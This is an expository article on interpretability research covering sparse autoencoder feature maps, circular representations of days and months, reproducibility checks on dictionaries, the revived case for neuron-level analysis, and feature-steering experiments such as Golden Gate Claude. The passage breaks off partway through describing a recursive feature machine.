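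### The search for parallelograms

Early research on word vectors found that king − man + woman ≈ queen, a famous example of finer structure. If this holds exactly, the four words form a parallelogram, and the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Such steps would be useful for controlling models, because adding a single vector could change the representation of any country into that of its capital.

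Li and colleagues searched for these shapes by calculating the differences between pairs of feature directions and grouping similar differences, but they found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined an early layer's activations for pairs of words with a known relation, such as countries and their capitals. The differences between the words depended heavily on word length, which has nothing to do with the relation.

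Suppose, for illustration, that the difference vector between a country's name and its capital's has one number for "capital of" and another that falls by 0.2 for every letter lost. Vienna is one letter shorter than Austria, so their difference vector is (1, −0.2). Bern is seven letters shorter than Switzerland, so theirs is (1, −1.4). The cosine similarity of the two vectors is only 0.73, although the relation is identical, and it would be 1 without the number for length.

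The researchers removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, a method that keeps the directions that best separate labelled groups. The steps then formed much tighter clusters, one for each relation, and the shapes came closer to having parallel sides. This is weaker evidence than an unaided search would have given, because the method used the labels to find directions that separate the relations. The researchers also showed the improvement on activations, not on the dictionary features where their original search had failed.

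### Days and months on a circle

When several features lie close together, they may be pieces of one concept that needs more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such concepts, counting only patterns that cannot be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude fail this test because knowing a place's latitude is little help in predicting its longitude. Dog breeds with a separate direction each also fail, because only one breed is active at a time. Points on a circle pass because the horizontal position restricts the vertical one, and both are usually active together.

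An autoencoder tends to represent a circle with many directions around it, each similar to the next. Two directions could describe every point, but both would be active most of the time, which the training penalizes. The researchers used this tendency to find circles. They grouped the features in dictionaries for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results.

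In both models, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in calendar order around circles. The years of the twentieth century followed a similar curve in GPT-2. An automatic score for patterns that cannot be split ranked the days 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2. The researchers found few other shapes they could interpret, and they don't know whether models contain few such shapes or the method missed them.

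Engels and colleagues then moved activations to different points on the circles while models did calendar arithmetic, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 day sums and 125 of the 144 month sums right. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, got 29 and 143 right. The researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's point on the circle. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, so that no other part of it could identify the original day.

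If the model uses the circle to work out which day it is, changing the position on the circle should change the answer to match the new day. In early layers, the shift towards the new answer was almost as large as when the researchers replaced the entire activation with one from a prompt about that day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, by which point the models had copied the day to the final token. When the researchers tried points all over the plane in Mistral, the answers suggested that the angle encoded the day.

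Moving the activation along the circle they had found with the dictionary also worked for changing the model's answer. At layer 8 of Mistral, this gave the new answer a lead of 2.0 over the old one in the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, compared with 2.6 for a circle fitted directly to these prompts at the same layer. But when the researchers used both circles on layer 6 without refitting them, the dictionary's circle gave a lead of 2.3 and the fitted one had practically no effect. In this case, a group of features found by observation alone was a better guide to intervention than one made for the task.

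*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether three models represent the days of the week as a continuous circle, and concluded that they have seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them. Earlier results from Engels and colleagues had suggested a continuous circle, because "very early" on a given day moved the activation slightly towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

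Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly newer model, showed the same small shifts. Clock times moved a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved it about as much. Pushing the day in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" halfway towards its neighbour changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute at most. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

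Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. Their activations stayed close to the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days. As the odds became more even, they moved inwards along that line instead of around the circle. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because the context shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, seven clusters remained.

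This affects steering along the circle. Steering in equal steps at layer 2 changed the output very little near each day and then abruptly between days. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier reported smooth changes, but they steered at layer 28, close to the output, where a change affects the model's choice of word almost directly. Gupta and colleagues caution that days are separate things. A concept that varies continuously, such as colour, might behave differently, but they did not test one.

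### Comparisons with human categories

Researchers can compare the models' maps with how people sort things into categories, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitized three classic studies covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. They took vectors for these items from more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and sorted the vectors into as many groups as people had used.

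Agreement with people was well above chance in every model. The adjusted mutual information score averaged about 0.45 for the vectors that a model looks up before any processing, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Size mattered less than one might expect: BERT-large, a model for analysing text rather than writing it, scored 0.60 with 340 million parameters, and word2vec did about as well as many modern models. Models therefore seem to need little more than simple word statistics to form broad categories. In a model whose training Shani and colleagues could follow in detail, agreement reached about 80% of its final level in the first tenth of training.

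Models matched people much less well on finer distinctions. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the researchers checked whether the vector for "robin" was also closer to the one for "bird". The correlation with people's ratings was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that generate text. These vectors were taken before any processing, which may be an unfair test of text-generating models, but vectors from the layers that separated the categories best did even worse on typicality.

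Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They score a set of categories by adding the information needed to specify an item's category to the spread of the vectors within each category, so lower scores are better. The models' groups scored better than human categories. But the algorithm that formed those groups minimizes that same spread, which gives it an advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes. Shani and colleagues found no correlation between this efficiency and how well a model did on a test of general knowledge.

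Vectors for isolated words may also miss how a model uses a concept in context. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), models inferred concepts from the prompt. The vectors from this task predicted people's judgements and matched patterns of activity in the human brain.

Other researchers have mapped concepts from models' answers, which also works for closed models. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, a Google model that also takes images, which of three objects was the odd one out. They collected about 4.7 million answers from each model and compared them with a similar number from people. From each set of answers, they worked out 66 numbers for each of 1,854 objects, so that objects judged to be alike had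 similar numbers.

Many of these dimensions had obvious meanings, such as "animal-related" or "food-related", and people and both models shared 38 of the 66. From an object's values on these dimensions, a simple classifier could choose the correct one of 18 categories 83% of the time for GPT-3.5, 78% for Gemini and 87% for people. People had separate dimensions for red, white and black, which both models lacked. This is partly because people saw photographs while GPT-3.5 received only text. The models made some finer distinctions, such as between wild animals and livestock or between frozen treats and hot drinks.

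*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and four models from OpenAI and Google rated about 4,442 words on the same scales. The models matched people better on qualities such as emotional arousal than on the senses or bodily movement. For the first group, the researchers found no sign in 16 of 28 comparisons that a model agreed with a person less than another person would. This fell to 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily movement, such as how far people experience a flower through actions of the torso. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual qualities.

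Steering works on a model's activations, though, and a map made from its answers doesn't show those directly. Du and colleagues made both kinds of map for two open models. The two maps correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, a model that handles images. In Qwen2-VL, the answers matched people much better (0.70) than the activations did (0.42). A model's answers can therefore group objects much as people do even when the distances between its activations are noticeably different.

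### Having a circle and using it

GPT-2 arranges its internal representations of days and months in circles, but it got only 8 of 49 sums with days right and 10 of 144 with months. Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right. The circles show that the model has learned the order of the days and months, but not that it can calculate with them.

Llama 3.1 8B can do these sums, and it also has the circles. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it does the sums by ordinary addition. To find six months after August, the eighth month, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. Small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic do something more like moving halfway around the circle of months.

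They worked this out by swapping parts of activations between prompts. At the final token, they could swap the starting month or the number to add separately until the model combines them in layer 18. After that, they could swap the answer instead. If the model were moving around the circle of months, the circle should be visible in layer 18, but they could not reliably find one at the final token until layers 22 to 25.

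They then moved the relevant part of the activation for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and Llama typically answered "February". They also did the reverse, moving that part of the activation from "six months after August" into an addition problem. In more than 60% of such swaps, the model gave the predicted sum (14 in this example) or that sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March but produced different numbers after the swap, so the moved part could not have been just a point on the circle of months. Llama had often added correctly even when it named the wrong month. For these questions, 63% of the swaps revealed the right sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October.

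Much of this work depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. The neurons use circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps, which suits decimal numbers, rather than every 12. On the circle that repeats every 10 steps, for example, 14 and 24 share a position. The researchers studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models may work differently.

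This fits with what Engels and colleagues found in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Their experiment changed the month the model started from, which the circle at the word for that month does represent. The experiment did not show how the model adds, and a plot of the circle could not have shown it either, because the months would lie in the same order whether later layers moved around the circle or turned the month into a number.

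## Checks on whether the maps are real

A dictionary is a trained network, so a map drawn from one mixes facts about the language model with effects of the dictionary's training. Researchers can separate the two by training dictionaries with different starting points, sizes or designs on the same model. If immunology features still lie close together, the group probably belongs to the model. Most of these checks compare single features, though, so they provide less evidence about groups.

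### Training the same dictionary twice

An autoencoder starts with random weights, which training improves. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then checked whether the same features appeared in each.

Features come in no particular order, so feature 12 in one dictionary might correspond to feature 9,000 in another. The researchers paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once for the encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active, and once for the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the rebuilt activation. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine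 similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Dictionaries of 32,768 features for one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42% of their features, and dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Allowing several features to have the same partner made almost no difference. Training more dictionaries helped only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

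Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an LLM's label for it predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary was active on fragments of words, often in languages other than English, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. Each dictionary therefore misses meaningful features that another run would have found. A developer who searches one dictionary for a dangerous concept and finds nothing cannot conclude that the model lacks it.

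Agreement between dictionaries was lower when they were larger and higher when they were trained for longer. It was also higher for dictionaries that penalize the size of the readings, like the one in the toy example, than for a newer design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest readings. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries of the older type, found that more than 90% of features were shared. Templeton and colleagues also used the older type for Claude 3 Sonnet, but their dictionaries were far larger, so neither figure applies to their map.

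Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. Agreement between those dictionaries is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

These percentages are all for single features. Two dictionaries could divide the same region of related concepts into different features. A feature-by-feature comparison would then show little agreement, even though the region was in the same place in both.

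### Dictionaries of different sizes

Templeton and colleagues found that one San Francisco feature became eleven in a larger dictionary, which raises the question of whether any dictionary size is the right one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested for two properties that a correct set of features should have: it leaves nothing out, and its features don't break down into simpler ones.

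To test the first property, they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. An added feature that reduces the error in the rebuilt activations carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. One that increases the error duplicates information already there, which the decoder then adds twice. For GPT-2, features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error.

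By that measure, 657 features in the 1,536-feature dictionary were new compared with the 768-feature one. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than at other times, about twice the rise in the larger dictionary's error. The smaller dictionary had no feature for the phrase, not even a coarser one.

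The larger dictionaries failed the second test. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions in one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the direction for the Android operating system included ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

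To check that these parts made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the labels of a feature's parts and asked which of five features the labels described. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. But the meta-SAE captured only 55% of the variation in the directions, and it is also a sparse autoencoder, so its parts are no more certain than the original features to be the model's own units.

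The parts do suggest why features are neighbours. Suppose two features are each an equal mixture of four perpendicular parts, and share two of them. Their cosine similarity is then 2/4 = 0.5. On this account, "Einstein" would lie near other scientists, other Germans and other words with a capital E because it would share a different part with each group. Turning up the Einstein feature would turn up all of those parts at once.

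Leask and colleagues also draw on a 2023 study in which Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic compared dictionaries of different sizes. Features with similar behaviour formed tight local clusters across the dictionaries. When the researchers plotted the features' directions in two dimensions, related concepts appeared in the same regions. Features within a cluster also had high cosine similarity, so the clusters were not just an effect of the plotting. This is some evidence that a cluster can persist when the number of features in it changes.

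### Comparison with random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether it is good evidence that a dictionary has found something real when its features have clear labels and changing them changes the output as expected. They ran the same tests on dictionaries that were partly random.

The first test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so that the answers could be checked. Each activation had 100 numbers, and about 20 features were active at a time. The autoencoders were set to match, with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones. When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs rebuilt about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the true features. One of them found 3 of the 3,200, counting a similarity above 0.8 as a success. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%.

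When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% of the features and the other designs found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four designs rebuilt about 71% of the variation, so a dictionary can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features. The artificial features had random directions and were active independently, so they formed no clusters, and this experiment cannot show whether autoencoders find clusters that exist.

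The researchers then trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer that Li and colleagues had mapped. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, so training could adjust when each feature was active but not its direction. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained the directions and the activation thresholds. In a softer version, they let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

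GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 200 features. To test the labels, a separate copy used that description to guess which of 100 passages activated the feature. The guesses were right 90% of the time for a fully trained dictionary and 88% for the soft version. Labels for partly random features included "terms related to measurements and quantities". In another test, the researchers tried to detect a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from the single most relevant feature. Accuracy was 70% whether the directions were trained or fixed at random. With tens of thousands of features, one is likely to match a broad concept by chance.

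In a harder test, which involved editing, the researchers copied some feature readings from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there. The score averages success at changing the country and success at preserving the other facts.

| Dictionary | Variation rebuilt | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72–0.74 |
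| Directions kept near random values | 79% | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 58% | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 60% | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different autoencoder designs with similar numbers of active features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match trained dictionaries, but only the soft version comes close on every test, and its directions can still move considerably during training. A direction that starts perpendicular to a concept is allowed to turn towards it until their similarity is 0.6. The versions with fixed parts did clearly worse at rebuilding and editing, so training the directions does help, although the labels and the single-feature detector mostly don't show it.

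The fixed random directions are the most relevant case for the map of groups. Directions drawn evenly at random in 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma's activations, typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so they form no neighbourhoods. If such features can still score well, good scores aren't evidence that distances between features mean anything. Li and colleagues' classifier is better evidence because they tested the distances themselves and got far better results with real directions than with random ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of dictionaries themselves.

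### Curved concepts in pieces

Dictionaries may disagree because each feature is a straight direction, while some concepts are curved. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how dictionaries handle curved concepts. In the simplest case, a few features define the flat space that contains the whole curve, and the same few are active at every point on it. Two perpendicular directions are enough for a circle, if the readings can also be negative. At the other extreme, each feature covers one short stretch of the curve and is inactive elsewhere.

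The researchers trained five autoencoder designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and studied concepts such as colours, temperatures, days and years. They found a pattern they call dilution, in which many partly redundant features covered each concept's curve, and rebuilding the curve took far more features than it had dimensions. For years, some features followed the last digit and so were active once every ten years, others followed the decade, and no single feature represented the calendar.

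They argue that this explains why retrained dictionaries disagree, since there are many equally good ways to cover a curve. The explanation works better for some shapes than others. Seven features evenly spaced around a circle are 51° apart. Rotating them by half a step leaves each one 26° from the nearest original, with a similarity of 0.90, so Paulo and Belrose would still count it as shared. But in three dimensions, a direction halfway between three perpendicular ones has a similarity of only 0.58 to each. Different ways of dividing up a concept could therefore account for many unshared features if the concept has at least three dimensions. Days of the week may be a poor example for another reason. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the model has seven separate states for them, one feature per day describes the concept accurately instead of fragmenting it.

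Bhalla and colleagues also tested which measures of similarity could group features correctly, using the three most relevant features for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). Measures based on which features were active together sorted the nine features correctly. Cosine similarity failed because two perpendicular directions can together describe the circle even though their cosine similarity is 0.

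One of the successful measures came from the Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it is not. The model gives each combination of active and inactive features a probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where hᵢ allows for how common feature i is, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between i and j. With just two features, no h and a J of 0.5, they would be in the same state 73% of the time. A negative J means that the features tend to exclude each other, as features for different stretches of one curve would. Groups of strongly linked features, positive or negative, are candidates for a single concept. Besides recovering known ones, the method found a group for measurement error and uncertainty in scientific writing.

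The test covered only nine features, and Engels and colleagues did find circles of days and months by grouping features by cosine similarity. But the result from Bhalla and colleagues makes it more likely that this method missed other shapes. Their result is also compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that features active in the same documents tend to point in similar directions, because that tendency held for very broad groups and may not hold for the few features that make up one concept.

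### How the tool sets the distances

The design of the autoencoder also affects how close together related features can lie. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, show why with a simple kind of autoencoder that uses the same directions to encode and decode, and has no biases. Suppose that an activation consists of two features with readings z₁ and z₂, and that their directions have a similarity of ρ. When the encoder tries to recover the first reading, it gets

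d₁ · x = z₁ + ρz₂

This is wrong unless ρ or z₂ is zero. If both readings are 1 and ρ is 0.6, the encoder returns 1.6 for the first feature instead of 1. Training therefore pushes features that are active together towards right angles. But if the encoder has a bias of −0.6, it returns 1, so the overlap can remain. Separate weights for the encoder and decoder also give the encoder more freedom. In experiments on Pythia 160M, designs with fewer of these freedoms had less overlap among features that were active together.

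The same model could therefore appear to have loose or tight clusters, depending on how the dictionary is designed. Costa and Tolooshams suggest multiplying the similarity of two features by how often they are active together and by the average product of their readings at those times. Two features that overlap but are never active together would score zero.

Making a dictionary larger doesn't remove its effect on the map either. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, compared 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They describe the error that remains with n features, k of them active, as

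error = A × n^(−α) + B

A, α and B depend on k and on the layer. B is the error that would remain however large the dictionary became. Researchers at OpenAI had earlier found an α of 0.181 for one layer of GPT-4, and Gemma's α at a similar depth was within about 0.03 of that. At 0.181, halving the error above B takes about 46 times as many features.

Extra features helped least in the layers where the activations formed the most curved shapes. In the larger Gemma model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in α between layers. Since curvature and the number of dimensions rise and fall together in real models, the researchers also built 150 artificial shapes to vary the two separately. Autoencoders rebuilt flat shapes almost perfectly. More curvature mainly raised the error that remained in the largest dictionary, while more dimensions mainly slowed the improvement from extra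 features.

Both effects have a simple geometric explanation. A straight line that touches a curve moves away from it on either side, so a dictionary needs many short, straight pieces to follow the curve. Halving the length of the pieces takes twice as many for a curve, but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many for a ten-dimensional shape. Zaher and colleagues could estimate B at only six layers of the real models, so their results only suggest a permanent limit. At the dictionary sizes trained so far, though, some of what a dictionary leaves out is probably curved structure rather than rare concepts that don't yet have their own features.

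### The case for neurons

These problems have revived interest in the model's own parts, which need no second network. A neuron is a single unit in an MLP layer. In models such as Llama and Qwen, each neuron has three fixed vectors g, u and w. From the vector x that reaches its layer, it computes an activation

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds a × w to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, so the neuron has little effect unless g · x is positive. Since u · x can have either sign, the neuron can add w or subtract it. Only the amount varies from token to token.

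Researchers had largely given up on neurons because so many responded to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to pictures of both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. When Anthropic's researchers rated how interpretable the neurons of a small language model were in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14. In a project the same year, OpenAI's researchers could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure. Models also seemed to represent concepts differently from layer to layer and to spread facts over many neurons. Superposition appeared to explain the mixed neurons, and researchers proposed using dictionaries to separate the concepts.

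A post on the forum LessWrong, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes the observation that a neuron responds to unrelated concepts from the theory of superposition, which holds that a model stores more features than it has neurons. The observation alone does not establish the theory. Suppose that two neurons represent one concept as (0.71, 0.71) and another as (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there is no superposition because the directions are perpendicular and there are no more concepts than neurons.

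In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for its best-known examples, some of which he had helped find. In the image model InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. After improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% were. Smaller versions of the network had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated concepts.

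In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units. In preliminary audits, about 90% of these units had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the percentages as a rough guide.

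Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so benefits if customers believe that models are readable. In November, his colleagues supplied more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model that sends each token to a few of its many sets of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen sets raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

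Research agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random features scored 88% on a similar test, so this result is weak evidence by itself. More impressively, the descriptions let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They also let a model simulate a neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

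inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the measurement of weak activations to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest only 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models are thus cleaner in proportion but leave more to read. Goodfire had also left out a set of neurons that is always on in its test model. With those counted, the share it kept was about 18%, not 7.8%.

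### What a neuron writes and what activates it

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on November 23 by researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme, added an argument that depends less on sparsity. Most earlier work had judged a neuron by the passages that activated it. Shone and Dunlap also examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active in a passage about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the writer of the Gospel of John. The neuron looks like a mixture of concepts when judged by what activates it, but in both cases it adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention the name.

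Judged this way, neurons looked much less mixed. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, they found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

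The 1% is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, so it neither conflicts with Cammarata's figures nor confirms them. It is also compatible with a neuron serving unrelated topics at different times. The "John" neuron adds one thing, but switching it off to make a model forget the password cracker might also affect its answers about the Gospels. A neuron can therefore be easy to interpret but a poor way to control the model. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* describes several tests researchers use for whether a unit has a single meaning, including whether its inputs are coherent and whether it plays one causal role, and notes that a unit can pass one test and fail another. Shone and Dunlap (2026) go on to use neurons for steering in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

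Dictionaries are still needed for the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues trained theirs, because it has no neurons of its own. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects directions to overlap in the residual stream but not among neurons, reasoning that saving space matters more in the stream and that overlap everywhere would create too much noise for the model to compute with. If that is right, the same model can have clean neurons and overlapping feature directions.

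Dictionaries also give a shorter description than neurons do. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries used fewer than 300 features for a token at one layer, whereas the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons across all its layers. The advantage may be smaller for specific questions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons described models as sparsely as dictionaries did, and used this to trace how models compute particular answers. Similarly, Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons for addition helped to explain a calculation that the circle of months did not.

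Anthropic's interpretability team, which made the Claude map, no longer focuses mainly on decomposing models into components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) attributes the change largely to the need for safety work that produces results soon. This change in priorities is not evidence that the dictionaries were wrong.

### Which parts of the map survive

The broad neighbourhoods have the best support, because researchers can find them without a sparse autoencoder. Shani and colleagues recovered human categories such as furniture and birds from models' own vectors, and Karkada and colleagues found the months in order in both word vectors and activations. A fault in sparse autoencoders can't explain those results. Among single features, the most frequently active ones are the most likely to reappear after retraining, and they were nearly the only ones that most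 autoencoders found in the artificial data.

Finer details are much less reliable. The number of features a concept has, the boundaries between them, and which feature is nearest to which can all change with the dictionary's seed, size or design. Researchers have mostly not tested whether particular clusters keep the same members after retraining. They could do so by sorting the features of several retrained dictionaries into groups and comparing which passages activate each group, without requiring individual features to match.

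Precise control is difficult because the specific features that somebody would want to turn up or down are the ones most likely to differ in another dictionary. A group such as "code and mathematics" is reliable but covers thousands of features. Adjusting a feature that appears in only one dictionary might still change the output in the intended way. Researchers can't tell this from the feature's label or neighbours, so they have to adjust it and see what the model writes.

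## Experiments that turn concepts up and down

Researchers have mostly adjusted one direction at a time to see how the model's output changes. A few have used the groupings, either by changing a whole set of features or by following the curve on which related concepts lie. These methods gave better control than adjusting a single direction, but only in narrow tests.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

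Templeton and colleagues named their Golden Gate Bridge feature based on the passages where it was most active. To check the name, they had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations. It rated the strong ones as highly consistent with the bridge, while weaker ones included text about other bridges and tourist attractions. The feature was also active on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several other languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. These findings are evidence that the feature is associated with the bridge, but they don't show that the model uses it.

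The researchers then clamped the feature to ten times its maximum reading, and Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum, Claude mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Both features would normally have been inactive on the prompts used. The features' names, which came from one set of passages, therefore predicted the effects of clamping in quite different ones.

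Researchers both raised and lowered a feature in Claude that represents errors in code. Raising it on correct code made Claude invent an error message. Pushing it far below zero on faulty code made Claude predict the output the code would have given without the fault. With a slightly different prompt, Claude rewrote the code without the fault, though this result depended on the details of the prompt. Raising a feature shows that it can produce a behaviour, and lowering it shows that the model was relying on it for that prompt, so the two tests together give stronger evidence than either alone.

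In the same week, Anthropic put Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up, online for 24 hours. It recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when someone asked how to spend $10, and it answered a request for a love story with one about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic contrasted this method with telling a model to play a part or training it on extra data, and called it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations.

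Anthropic altered only one feature out of millions, but most of Claude's replies then mentioned the bridge whether or not it was relevant. The demonstration showed that the feature causes Claude to write about the bridge. It didn't show that anyone could use the feature for a practical purpose, such as getting more detail about the bridge in a travel guide without changing the advice on hotels. Anthropic didn't claim that it did, and warned users to expect odd behaviour.

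### How the *Science* method finds a concept

The method in the February 2026 *Science* paper starts from labelled examples of a chosen concept. An algorithm called a recursive feature machine trains a predictor, finds which directions in the activations the predictor depends on, and retrains it with more weight on those directions. Beaglehole and colleagues describe the steps in the 2025 version of their work.

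The first step is to write labelled prompts. One of the concepts in the *Science* paper is a fear of marriage. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) followed the same procedure with 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness", and asked the model for its thoughts on each. Half of the prompts began with an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage, and these get the label 1. The others get 0.

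The researchers run the prompts through the model and record the activation of a token near the end of each one. For every layer, they then train a separate predictor that compares a new activation z with the recorded ones. The comparison uses a kernel, a formula that turns distance into similarity:

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)) / L)

The result is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. L sets how quickly it falls. M is a table of numbers that decides how much each direction counts towards the distance, and at the start all directions count equally. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities,

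f(z) = Σ αᵢ K(z, xᵢ)

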